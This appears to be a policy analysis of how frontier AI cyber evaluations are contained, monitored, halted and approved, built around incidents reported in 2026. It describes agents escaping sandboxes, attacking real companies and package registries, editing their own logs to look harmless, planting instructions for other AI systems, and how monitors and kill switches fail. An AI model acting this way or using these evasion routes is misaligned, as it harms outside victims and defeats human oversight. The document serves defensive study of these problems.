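In August OpenAI put higher-risk work behind stronger barriers, but in September a research model still gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models test the containment continually. OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to the new environments.

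The remaining dispute is mostly about exceptions. Lahav wants controlled access for certain models, and AISI and Anthropic both allow for it, but they have yet to agree on what a tester must show to get it. Anthropic's condition, that testers can detect and halt a bad run, is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't help with actions that do their damage immediately. A fraudulent message, for example, may reach a stranger before anyone halts the run, so the gateway has to hold outgoing messages until a person has read them.

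### Designing the task so that the agent stays inside

The task itself can give an agent reasons to stay in the range or to leave it. The US agencies recommend instructions that clearly state the task's scope and any restrictions. Anthropic also wants every prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence is false if somebody misconfigures the machine. A model that discovers this has to guess what else in the prompt is false. The instruction still applies when the connection is open, but a model can ignore it, so a written scope is the weakest layer of containment.

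Checking that a task is possible removes one common reason for a model to leave the test environment. Anthropic asks partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, while AISI is adding checks that an agent can solve it by the intended route. AISI's check is better, because a task that is solvable in principle can still be impossible when the test runs. In two of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target. In one of those two, it then scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet for an alternative.

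The surest check is to run a known solution from inside the agent's environment shortly before the test, and to cancel the test if the solution fails. Benchmarks like ExploitGym can't fully pass this check because some of their tasks have no known solution, but testers could run those tasks separately under tighter containment.

Evaluators also need to check the names in their test materials. Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional one. In another case, a document in the fictional environment mentioned a software package that did not exist on the real public registry, and Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name. Searching for every company, domain and package name in the materials takes minutes and would have caught both problems.

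Better still, testers can use names that nobody else can own. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, has reserved endings such as ".test" and ".example" for purposes like this, along with blocks of numerical addresses that work only on private networks. But a model can tell from a ".test" address that it is being tested. A tester who wants realism can register an ordinary-looking domain for a few dollars a year, so that an agent that does get online will find only the tester's own page there.

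### A worked containment scale

Fully isolating every test would be wasteful, and OpenAI's delays show how much it can slow work down. The alternative is to match containment to what makes a particular test dangerous. OpenAI already does a simple version of this by requiring its strictest safeguards for any work that involves Astra or relates to hacking. That rule is easy to apply, but it would have missed a case like the false police tip.

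A fuller scale could score each test from 0 to 2 on three features and add up the results.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model capability** | Tests show that it can't complete realistic break-ins | It can break into weakly defended systems | It can break into well-defended systems, or nobody has tested it |
| **Safeguards removed** | None | Some filters off | All cyber classifiers off |
| **Access needed** | Nothing outside the sandbox | Reading or downloading from outside | Sending anything outside |

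An untested model gets a 2 for capability until results justify a lower score. This applies the Australian directorate's general advice on AI agents, which is to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature (ASD, 2026). The total score sets the containment level, and each level includes the requirements of those below it.

| Total | Level | What testers must do |
|---|---|---|
| **0–1** | 1 | Use a single-use machine, block all traffic the task doesn't need, and write down the scope |
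| **2–3** | 2 | Use credentials that expire with the run, send outside traffic through a monitored gateway, and have a person approve anything the agent sends |
| **4–5** | 3 | Put at least two independent barriers between the agent and the internet, share no services with other work, replace live sites with recorded copies, and have the model attempt a supervised escape first |
| **6** | 4 | Use dedicated machines that can reach only simulated systems or systems whose owners have agreed in writing |

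As a first example, a retailer might want to know whether a small released model, with its filters on, can spot security mistakes in the retailer's live online shop. The model scores 0 for capability and 0 for safeguards, but it scores 2 for access because it has to fill in forms on a live site. The total of 2 puts the test at Level 2, where an employee has the tedious job of approving each form before it goes out. If the retailer tests the model on a private copy of the shop instead, the access score falls to 0 and Level 1 is enough.

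Suppose a developer wants to turn off the cyber classifiers on an unreleased, untested model and measure how well it exploits known flaws in old software. The agents need standard packages. The test scores 2, 2 and, for access, 1. The total of 5 puts it at Level 3, so the developer has to copy the packages into the sandbox. Copying them lowers the access score to 0, but the total of 4 is still within Level 3. Level 3 is the right result because OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was meant to give them only packages.

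Finally, suppose a contractor wants to find out whether the same unfiltered model could break into a working company from the internet, partly by writing to its staff. This test scores 6. The contractor would have to build a simulated company or get the agreement of a real one, its staff and its hosting provider. Either way, the test will be less realistic than the contractor wanted, and a few questions about deception will go unanswered.

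The score for access is the easiest to get wrong. Irregular's customers would have entered 0 because they believed the machines were offline, and AISI might have entered 1 because it wanted agents to download tools. In both cases the agents could send any data out, which scores 2. Before each run, testers should try to reach an outside address and send something to it from the agent's machine, then remove any access the task doesn't need.

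The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and a model can have a low total score even when one of its three features is seriously dangerous. A very capable untested model with its filters on and no outside access totals only 2, the same as the retailer's small model. That is too low if the model can get round its own filters, and nobody will know whether it can until they test it. A cautious standard would require at least Level 3 for any model that scores 2 for capability and can run code. This would make the scale stricter for frontier developers, who can best afford it, and change nothing for the retailer.

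## What must be watched during a test, and how fast must it be stopped?

Containment can fail even at the strictest level, so testers also need to notice when an agent goes beyond the test's limits and stop it. They can watch its network traffic, the commands it runs, the transcript of its work and its use of credentials.

Network traffic shows where data is going and how much is being sent, which is how AISI caught its agents. A single monitored gateway, which NIST, NSA and CISA recommend for containment, also lets testers watch traffic in one place. But traffic to a permitted service can look normal while an agent is misusing that service, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service.

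Commands show what an agent is attempting, often before any data leaves. A command that searches the network for weak machines would alarm an office security team, but in a cyber evaluation the tester may have asked for it. The monitor therefore needs to compare each command with a list of permitted targets, which a tester who has written a proper scope for the agent already has.

Transcripts add the model's written reasoning, which may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. That reasoning can also mislead reviewers. Claude kept describing real systems as simulated, and a reviewer who believed it would have let the attack continue. Testers should store transcripts where the agent can't alter them. AISI reported that an agent in its test submitted malicious code and, after somebody publicly challenged the code, edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

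Credentials are the simplest to watch, because an agent has no legitimate reason to use a key from outside the exercise. Testers can also plant decoy keys, called canary tokens, that do nothing except raise an alarm. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that a careful human attacker may avoid a decoy, but an agent issuing thousands of commands could trigger one within the first hour. In a hacking test, testers must place the decoy outside the assigned target, since stealing keys inside it may be part of the task.

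According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI also uses classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. Automated investigators then examine anything unusual for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destruction or attempts to get round safeguards.

### Reviewing, alerting and blocking

Testers can use all this information during a run or after it. Reviewing it afterwards helps them find victims and improve the next test, but it's too late to protect anyone from the run under review. AISI says its security team found the July traffic after the fact, through general monitoring. AISI is now introducing monitoring designed to watch evaluations as they run, which can flag or block out-of-scope actions.

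The word "monitored" can mean that a system blocks an agent's actions or only flags them. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers who use its models, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for the verdict. For some kinds of request, the system can block further execution. For others, it can send an alert but does not stop the conversation automatically, and one type of request isn't covered at all. A standard that required just "real-time monitoring" would let a tester choose the version that only sends alerts.

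Even the label "real-time" is unreliable. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) applies it to the system OpenAI was using to monitor its internal coding agents in March. But SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that this system reviewed sessions after they had ended, too late to stop anything in them.

Blocking slows a test because the agent must wait while the monitor decides. Mythos Preview averaged 289 model calls per task on ExploitGym. If a check took two seconds per call, it would add almost ten minutes to a run that averaged 102 minutes. The tester could extend the time limit to keep the scores fair, or make the agent wait only before actions that would leave the sandbox and let the monitor read everything else as it happens. The second option is better, since an action that stays inside a sealed range can usually be reviewed later.

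### What the published response times measure

The response times that testers have published can't be compared directly, because they measure different parts of the process.

| Time | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| **AISI: up to three days** | An agent first goes out of bounds | Security monitoring raises an alert |
| **AISI: about an hour** | Security monitoring raises an alert | Staff have ended every run and isolated the machines |
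| **OpenAI's coding agents in March: 30 minutes** | A session ends | The monitor has reviewed it |
| **OpenAI's urgent alerts: 30 minutes** | The system pages staff | Staff have shown that the alarm is false, or must pause the activity |
| **OpenAI's Control Room: 35 seconds** | Somebody or something orders a halt | The model produces no more output |

OpenAI's older 30-minute figure was a target for reading finished work. The newer one, which SecurityWeek describes, is a deadline for staff. An alarm pages security and research staff at once, and they must pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

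The 35 seconds cover only the last step. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and can stop them. When a monitor or a person triggers a halt, the system marks the job as terminated. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions that takes time to expire. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and eventually wants to stop jobs instantly.

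Thirty-five seconds is fast, but activity can continue after the model stops responding. A program that the agent has already started may keep running without further calls to the model, and a malicious package stays on a public registry until someone removes it. AISI's hour included working out what was happening, ending the runs and isolating the machines, so a fair comparison would add to the 35 seconds the time OpenAI's staff need to decide what to do and to clean up.

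### How much an agent can do before it stops

The total time matters more than any one of its parts, and testers can estimate its effect with two formulas:

exposure = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt

actions taken = rate × exposure × parallel runs

Suppose 50 agents are running in parallel, each taking three actions a minute, which is close to Mythos Preview's rate on ExploitGym if each model call produces about one action. The monitor needs 10 minutes to raise an alarm, staff use their full 30 minutes to decide, and the halt takes 35 seconds. Exposure is 40.6 minutes, and if all 50 agents have gone out of bounds, they take about 6,100 actions in that time. Making the halt instant would prevent fewer than 90 of them. Pausing the agents automatically at the alarm, and letting staff decide afterwards whether it was false, would prevent 4,500.

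Multiplying by 50 makes sense only if the agents share a way out. For a single stray agent, the total is about 120. Sharing is a realistic assumption because about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the unsanctioned message channel in July.

AISI's exposure lasted three days and an hour, and nearly all of that time passed before detection. Faster alerts would have shortened it far more than an instant decision and a perfect off switch, which together would have cut it by less than 2%.

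OpenAI had the opposite problem on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody ended the run by hand until two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. The model had about 168 minutes in total, enough for roughly 500 actions at the illustrative rate. If the alert had triggered a working 35-second halt, the model would have had time for fewer than 50.

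A wrong decision by staff can delay a halt indefinitely. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff received a real alert and let the evaluation continue. The company's current rule would have required them to pause it, because nobody could have proved that the alarm was false. This change of default probably matters more than the 35-second halt.

Testers can also use the formulas to set a target. If they will tolerate at most 100 out-of-bounds actions from one agent working at three a minute, exposure has to stay under about 33 minutes. If deciding to stop the agent takes 30 minutes and halting it takes 35 seconds, less than three minutes are left for detection. An automatic pause would remove the wait for a decision, leaving more than 32 minutes.

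The number of actions is a crude measure of danger. AISI's agents mostly did ordinary work over those three days, and AISI counted only 19 out-of-bounds actions. But the false police tip took a single action, and no response time is short enough to prevent that.

### Why a good monitor can still be wrong most of the time

Automatic pauses are less attractive if most alarms are false, which can happen even with an accurate monitor when bad runs are rare.

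The table shows how a hypothetical monitor would handle 100,000 runs, first if 8% of them were bad and then if 0.1% were. The monitor catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The 8% rate is close to that in AISI's test, where 10 of 122 runs were bad. The 0.1% rate is an assumption about a much better-behaved model.

| | 8% of runs are bad | 0.1% of runs are bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad runs** | 8,000 | 100 |
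| **Bad runs caught** | 7,600 | 95 |
| **Bad runs missed** | 400 | 5 |
| **Good runs wrongly flagged** | 4,600 | 4,995 |
| **Total flagged** | 12,200 | 5,090 |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | 62% | 1.9% |

At the higher rate, most flagged runs contain a real problem, but at the lower rate more than 98% of alarms are false, even though the monitor is equally accurate. As developers make their models safer, they will therefore have less reason to believe each alarm.

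This is also too much work for human reviewers. If each flag takes 15 minutes to check, 5,090 flags take nearly 1,300 hours, or more than 13 hours for each bad run found. If the runs were spread evenly over ten days, a reviewer would get an alert about every three minutes, day and night, and each alert would start its own 30-minute clock. Reviewers who have just dismissed 50 false alarms are likely to give the next alert less attention than it needs. Pausing every flagged run automatically would take the time pressure off reviewers, but it would also interrupt almost 5,000 good runs.

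A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another monitor with the same accuracy examined only the 5,090 flagged runs, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag about 90 of the bad runs and 250 of the good ones. Reviewers could examine these 340 cases in about 85 hours, and more than a quarter of the cases would be real. However, the two monitors together would miss about ten bad runs, compared with five for the first monitor alone. If both are copies of one model reading the same transcript, they will also tend to make the same mistakes, and the second will remove fewer false alarms than calculated here.

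OpenAI uses a sequence of this kind, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Activation probes, which read the model's internal state, come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, before any human response. The checks that need little compute can run on everything, and people see only what the more compute-intensive checks still flag.

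Some evidence suggests that the number of alerts can be kept manageable. In the five months to March 2026, OpenAI's earlier monitor analysed tens of millions of coding sessions. Ellis reports that about 1,000 sessions raised moderate alerts that needed human review, many from deliberate red-teaming, and none raised an alert of the highest severity. That is at most about one session in 10,000. But these figures don't show how many bad sessions the monitor missed. Cyber evaluations are probably also harder to monitor than office coding, because much of the permitted work looks like an attack.

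### Can AI watch AI?

In October, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in test environments. Johnson reports that Painter attributed this to the volume of data.

The number of transcripts limits how much people can review. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic would have needed about 153,000 hours, or more than 75 working years. If a rule required people to read every transcript, large evaluations would become impossible or, more likely, testers would ignore the rule.

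However, an AI monitor built on the model under test may share its blind spots. Another copy of Mythos 5, for example, might accept the tested copy's bad reasons for thinking that its victims were simulated. A monitor from another developer is less likely to share every error, though in a later study AISI found similar reasoning in models from more than one company.

The agent under test can also try to influence an AI monitor, because the monitor has to read what the agent writes. AISI found that one of its agents had planted malicious instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might read and follow them. The instructions targeted coding tools rather than AISI's monitors, but the same trick could work on any AI system that treats a transcript as instructions. It can't work on a fixed rule, such as one that cuts the connection when traffic goes to an unlisted address.

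Johnson reads the US guidance as a caution against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain models under test. The passage he quotes is a narrower instruction to organisations to test their controls with both people and AI before using them. The broader caution is still sensible. Security and AI experts have told his publication that combining human oversight, technical controls and AI works best.

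People aren't a reliable last resort either, since they made the decision on 27 June. But they are better placed than a monitor to telephone the company whose server appears in the log, or to ask the engineer who set up the test whether a connection was supposed to exist. A sensible division of labour would be for fixed rules to block what is plainly outside the scope, AI to read everything else, and people to handle the cases that need outside knowledge. OpenAI similarly warns its customers that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work. It says a flag means only that somebody should review the agent's actions, and that customers should still require human approval for consequential ones.

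People should also read a small random sample of the runs that no monitor flagged. If they review only flagged runs, they will find false alarms but won't learn about a missed incident until a victim reports it.

### Testing the monitor and rehearsing the stop

One of the US agencies' ten practices is to validate and secure the monitors themselves. OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and uses red-teaming. Outside testers nonetheless found gaps in the system's coverage.

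Recorded incidents are a good first test of a monitor because the right answer is known, but a monitor that catches last summer's attacks may still miss new ones. A standard should require testers to publish how many bad runs they planted along with the percentage caught, because the number of runs affects how precisely the test measures the catch rate. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 planted runs, its true catch rate on runs of that kind could be anywhere from about 89% to 98% (a 95% Wilson interval).

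Developers also need to avoid training the model to hide bad behavior from the monitor. If they penalize the model in training whenever the monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and behave just as badly. The monitor would then flag fewer problems because it had become worse at detecting them.

The off switch also needs testing, as the events of 20 September showed. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to run drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. They also recommend a response policy that sets out in advance what to do in defined scenarios. This saves time during an incident, when an on-call engineer may otherwise hesitate to stop an expensive run.

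OpenAI built Control Room to fail closed: if the system breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the software refuses the jobs' requests until service returns. 凤凰网 reports that this covers all of the company's frontier-model research and that OpenAI is extending it to other research. The design removes one way for a shutdown to fail unnoticed. However, a fault in Control Room can also stop all that research at once, which may tempt frustrated engineers to build a bypass, so auditors should look for one.

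A useful drill would have a harmless agent break a rule at a time the on-call staff don't know in advance. Observers would time the detection, the decision and the halt separately, then check that the agent's programs had ended, its credentials no longer worked and its connection was closed. In some drills they should disable the automatic stop without telling the responders, because a team that has practised only with a working automatic stop may assume that a run has stopped once someone acknowledges the alert.

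Some of these drills should take place at weekends. The agents' attack on Hugging Face ran from a Saturday to a Monday. AISI's agents first went out of bounds on a Saturday, and no alert came until Tuesday. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on a Sunday. A few dates don't prove that weekends are more dangerous, but agents keep running then, while many staff are off. A small evaluator that can't afford someone on call could pause its riskiest runs on Friday evening.

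## Who should approve a test, and who may restart one after an accident?

Pausing the riskiest runs on Friday evening works only if someone is responsible for considering a pause and has the authority to order it. The usual method is a sign-off, a recorded decision by a named person or body that a test may begin, continue or restart.

Each approval should cover a specific model, with specific safeguards off and specific access, in a specific environment. Approving "cyber evaluations" in general is too broad, because the danger depends on how these combine. AISI's open connection, for example, became much more dangerous once Mythos 5 was using it. An approval should therefore lapse when the team changes the model, the prompts, the network or the time limit.

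### What the approver needs to see

The approver can't inspect everything, so the team has to provide the evidence. Its file should start with a threat model, a written account of what could go wrong, how, and who would be harmed.

| What the team submits | What it should contain | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat model** | The worst this agent could do with its access if it ignored its instructions | AISI relied on a judgement about weaker models |
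| **Containment evidence** | Results of a connection test and an escape attempt, dated after the last change | Anthropic and Irregular both believed that connected machines were offline |
| **Person in charge** | One name per shift, with power to stop every run | OpenAI's incident leaders still had not heard on 6 July about a message board that responders found on 27 June |
| **Stop criteria** | Events that end one run, and events that end them all | OpenAI's on-call staff decided that a real alert did not require a stop |
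| **Outside contacts** | Owners of every service the agent can reach, and an address where strangers can report trouble | Hugging Face went to the police without knowing whose agents had broken in |

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend this kind of inbound channel so that outsiders affected by a test can reach the organisation running it. The channel requires few resources and helps even when the team has failed to predict who the victim will be.

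The approver should also ask what decision depends on the result. If nobody can name one, the test isn't worth much risk. An approver might reasonably have asked OpenAI for shorter runs on ExploitGym's unsolved tasks.

### From request to decision

Suppose a developer's evaluation team asks to test an unreleased model against a simulated company, with all the cyber classifiers off. The team wants 200 ten-hour runs, 50 at a time, and wants the agents to read software manuals on the live web. On the containment scale described earlier, the team gives the test 2 points for an untested model, 2 for the missing classifiers and 1 for web access, for a total of 5, which puts it at Level 3.

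A security engineer tries to send a file out from one of the agents' machines and succeeds. Access should have scored 2, so the total is 6 and the request goes back. On Tuesday the team copies the manuals into the sandbox and closes the connection, which brings the total down to 4. Level 3 still requires a supervised escape attempt, during which the model finds a storage drive that the test machines share with another project. The team removes the drive and repeats the attempt. The team also discovers that its fictional company has the same name as a real dental supplier, and switches to a domain that the developer owns.

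The approver receives the file on Wednesday. The monitor takes ten minutes to raise an alarm, and stopping the agents takes another 35 seconds. At three actions a minute each, 50 agents could take about 1,600 actions before they stopped. The approver has the team start with five agents, which cuts that number to about 160. The team may go up to 50 only after a staged violation has triggered the alarm and ended a run. Starting with fewer agents lengthens the test from 40 hours to 50. Any traffic to an unlisted address will pause all the runs, and the approval expires in two weeks.

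A first batch with no incidents would be little evidence against rare escapes. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Even at one in 10,000, five runs would have about a 0.05% chance of at least one incident, compared with 39% for a campaign of 5,000 runs. Starting with five agents is useful because it tests the alarm and the stop.

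Irregular says its typical turnaround is 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations on several models, often with different settings. Careful approval won't fit into that time unless the security staff have already examined the environment and need to recheck only what has changed. The developer should allow more time for a new environment.

An approval process can also fail when there is too much to review. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could properly review them, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a compliance vendor's account of an Anthropic post. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. Its review flagged more than 10% of them, for faults ranging from broken tasks to chances for the model to cheat. These were training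 environments rather than cyber tests, but an approver with too many cyber tests to review will have the same trouble.

### Who should sign

The team that built the test knows it best, but the team also wants the result and usually has a deadline. It should be free to stop a run at any time, but it shouldn't decide alone whether to start a dangerous one.

A separate security team doesn't have that deadline. Its staff know how to check a network, and at AISI the security team spotted the agents' traffic. They may know less about how a model behaves when it gets stuck, so they need the evaluators' help with the threat model.

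Johnson reports that the US agencies want senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to hear about the relevant risks before they decide. Executives can do things that an engineer can't, such as delay a launch or pay for separate machines. But they also have the most to gain from an early launch, and an executive who signs 40 requests a week will probably stop reading them.

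Anyone on duty should be able to stop a run, and an urgent stop should not need an executive's approval. Waiting for approval gives an agent more time to do harm, and the person on duty may hesitate to wake an executive at 3 a.m. Only a few people should be able to restart the run.

An outsider has no stake in the launch date, but few outsiders know this work, and a compulsory outside signature on every test would create a long queue. It makes sense to save them for the most dangerous tests. The signatures could follow the containment levels:

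| Containment level | Who approves the start |
|---|---|
| **1** | The team's leader |
| **2** | The security function |
| **3** | The security function and a senior executive |
| **4** | The security function, a senior executive and an outside reviewer |

After a control incident, restarting a test would need the signatures required one level up. At Level 4, the highest level, the signatories could publish their reasons for restarting. Exactly who has the authority to approve tests and restarts matters less than settling it in writing before an accident.

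Developers' published rulebooks don't fill this gap. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get round oversight, so it mostly doesn't cover sandboxed tests of unreleased models.

### When a contractor supplies the environment

Sign-off is harder when two organisations each control half of the test. Irregular's scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company break into a production database. The instructions gave the model a fictional company's name and the target's internal addresses, and internet access was on. Irregular says it normally checks such names but missed a little-known real domain in this case.

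Irregular blames most of the trouble on internet access controls, while Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. The explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that nobody had to confirm the internet connection in writing. Irregular now plans to document each challenge's setup, assumptions and parameters, and to agree on them with its customers. It also wants to recheck evaluations before each run, partly because somebody can register a fictional company's name as a real domain after the designers have checked it.

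These are good fixes, but even with a shared document, each side may still assume the other did the checking. The contractor should answer for the network, the names, the logs and whether the tasks can be solved. The developer should answer for what the model can do and which safeguards are off. Both should test the connection separately, since the test takes minutes and a mistake can put a stranger's database at risk.

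The developer should give the final approval, but the contractor should be free to refuse. The developer knows most about the model, and when the model runs on its servers, it can end any run by declining further requests, even if the contractor's staff are unavailable. Anthropic already uses this position to set terms for outside evaluators. Captain Compliance reports that those running higher-risk cyber tests must monitor the model continuously, and must alert a person and end the run if the model crosses the agreed boundary.

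A developer with this power over the people who check its claims could call an environment unsafe to delay an embarrassing test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI's whole operating model, which depends on seeing models before release, is under threat, so even a state evaluator might find it hard to argue. A standard should require the developer to state which containment requirement the evaluator has failed, and to approve the test once the evaluator has fixed the problem.

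The agreement also has to cover what happens after an accident. Irregular wants companies to settle in advance how they will share forensic evidence such as transcripts, which may contain a developer's secrets. It held back its own public account until the customers involved had published theirs. That was considerate to the customers, but other evaluators had to wait longer for Irregular's lessons.

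### How the restarts of 2026 went

By the end of the year there were enough pauses to compare.

| Who paused | What stopped | For how long | Changes tied to the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, July** | Cyber evaluations | Two days | Repairs to the known flaws in the package service |
| **Anthropic, July** | All cyber evaluations; later, higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments; outside tests were running again by 31 August | Hardened sandboxes, live monitoring, rules for outside evaluators |
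| **AISI, August** | Its highest-risk cyber evaluations | About two months | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring, a reassessment of test design |
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks; longer for some work | Case-by-case checks against new security standards |
| **OpenAI, September** | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | No live internet access in frontier training |
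| **Anthropic, October** | Live internet access in internal evaluations | No end date | Confirmation that monitoring reliably catches unintended actions |

OpenAI's July restart is the clearest failure, because agents escaped through the repaired service the next day. The agents had already taken over that service once, so OpenAI had good reason to look for more vulnerabilities before relying on it again.

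AISI did better by publishing its conditions in August, before it knew how long they would take to meet. On 1 October it announced that it had made all three changes and could resume most evaluation activity, with more security work to follow. An inspector could check the internet controls and the monitoring. The promise to reassess how it designs evaluations is weaker, because AISI could keep it without changing any of them. AISI itself judged that it had met the conditions, though with the National Cyber Security Centre's support.

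OpenAI's August pause was broader than the one in July. SmarterX, an AI education company, reports that the August pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models intended for release. OpenAI then restored a more limited and secure way for models to run code, and assessed each workload before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first. That order makes sense because a company that also halts its safety research will take longer to find out what went wrong.

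eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the largest planned training run stayed on hold while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of its Preparedness Framework. A company that rewrites its rules while an expensive run is on hold has a reason to write rules that the run can pass. Publishing the new version well before the restart would at least let outsiders compare it with the old one.

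The August measures did not prevent the escape of 20 September, when the automatic shutdown failed. A restart after such an event should require proof that the shutdown works, preferably from a drill that the staff on duty don't expect.

Anthropic's October condition is sound in principle, but Anthropic needs to put a number on "reliably". For example, to be 95% confident that its monitoring catches at least 95% of violations, the company could plant 59 violations of the kind it worries about and require the monitor to catch them all. If the monitor missed any, Anthropic would have to improve it and repeat the test with new examples. Passing wouldn't prove the monitor reliable, because real violations may differ from planted ones, but everyone would know what had to happen before the connection was restored.

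Anthropic had tried something closer to this in the spring. Captain Compliance reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that teams could return to their old jobs only after meeting defined exit criteria. Environments that failed the April review had to be repaired before they went back into training. Restarting work piece by piece is slower than lifting a pause on a set date, but one unfinished repair doesn't hold up everything else.

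### Safety cases and stage reviews

After the September pause, OpenAI introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A safety case starts with a claim, such as "an agent in this run cannot affect outside systems for more than one minute". The people writing it break the claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each.

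For a training run like the one in September, the smaller claims might be that no route to the internet exists, that an alert follows quickly if an agent finds one, and that the alert stops the run. Attempts to break out would test the first claim, and drills would test the other two. In September, only the second claim would have been true. The approver can tell which repairs to demand from separate claims like these, but not from a general assurance that the environment is secure.

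The weakness is that the developer writes the case for its own run. A skilled writer can make weak evidence look sound, and a busy executive may readily accept it. Someone with the time and authority to challenge the case should review it before the executive decides, and the developer should keep that person's objections on file.

Stage reviews leave a gap because a model can go through dangerous tests in research, before its first review. The trouble with OpenAI's package service began in training, so a review at the end of research would have come too late. Safety cases for training runs could close much of this gap if OpenAI also requires them for separate evaluations such as ExploitGym.

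### Outsiders inside the laboratories

In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR staff employee-like access and compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Unlike bank examiners, who have a regulator's authority, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

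OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies the behaviour of AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies their inner workings). The protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

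Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) had already argued for this access. It said that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo benefits from this argument, but METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) supports it. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks and found that, when they began, it did not cover reinforcement learning runs.

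The assessors at OpenAI have narrower jobs than that argument calls for. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or their developer's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Both are worth doing, but neither includes approving a hazardous test or a restart. Six weeks is also short, since a developer may begin testing its next model soon afterwards.

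Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. But he concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge of 12 September, and hopes that the pilot leads to something stronger.

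Limits on publication can do more damage than they appear to. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might help other developers. Developers will have similar reasons to redact findings about containment. A developer can fairly ask for a delay while it repairs a hole, but it shouldn't be able to remove the finding that its containment failed. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which is a useful protection. Without it, readers can't tell whether an assessor is silent because it found no problems or because OpenAI didn't let it look.

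METR takes part in both companies' programmes, which strengthens the complaint that a few small organisations do too much of this work. If METR overlooks a type of failure, it may do so at both companies. It would also find it harder to criticise one company bluntly if it feared that the other would then withdraw its invitation. Critics favour incident-response firms, but state bodies could also do some of the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count organisations like AISI in ten other countries. Some of the proposals before Congress include government examiners, who would have firmer authority but don't exist yet.

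Meanwhile, the assessors already on site could also check whether a developer has met its own conditions for restarting after a control incident. The developer would show them the conditions and the evidence for each, and they would publish whether they had seen proof that it had met them. They would not need the power to block a restart, but a developer that restarted without their confirmation would have to explain why.

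## What must be reported after an incident, to whom and how fast?

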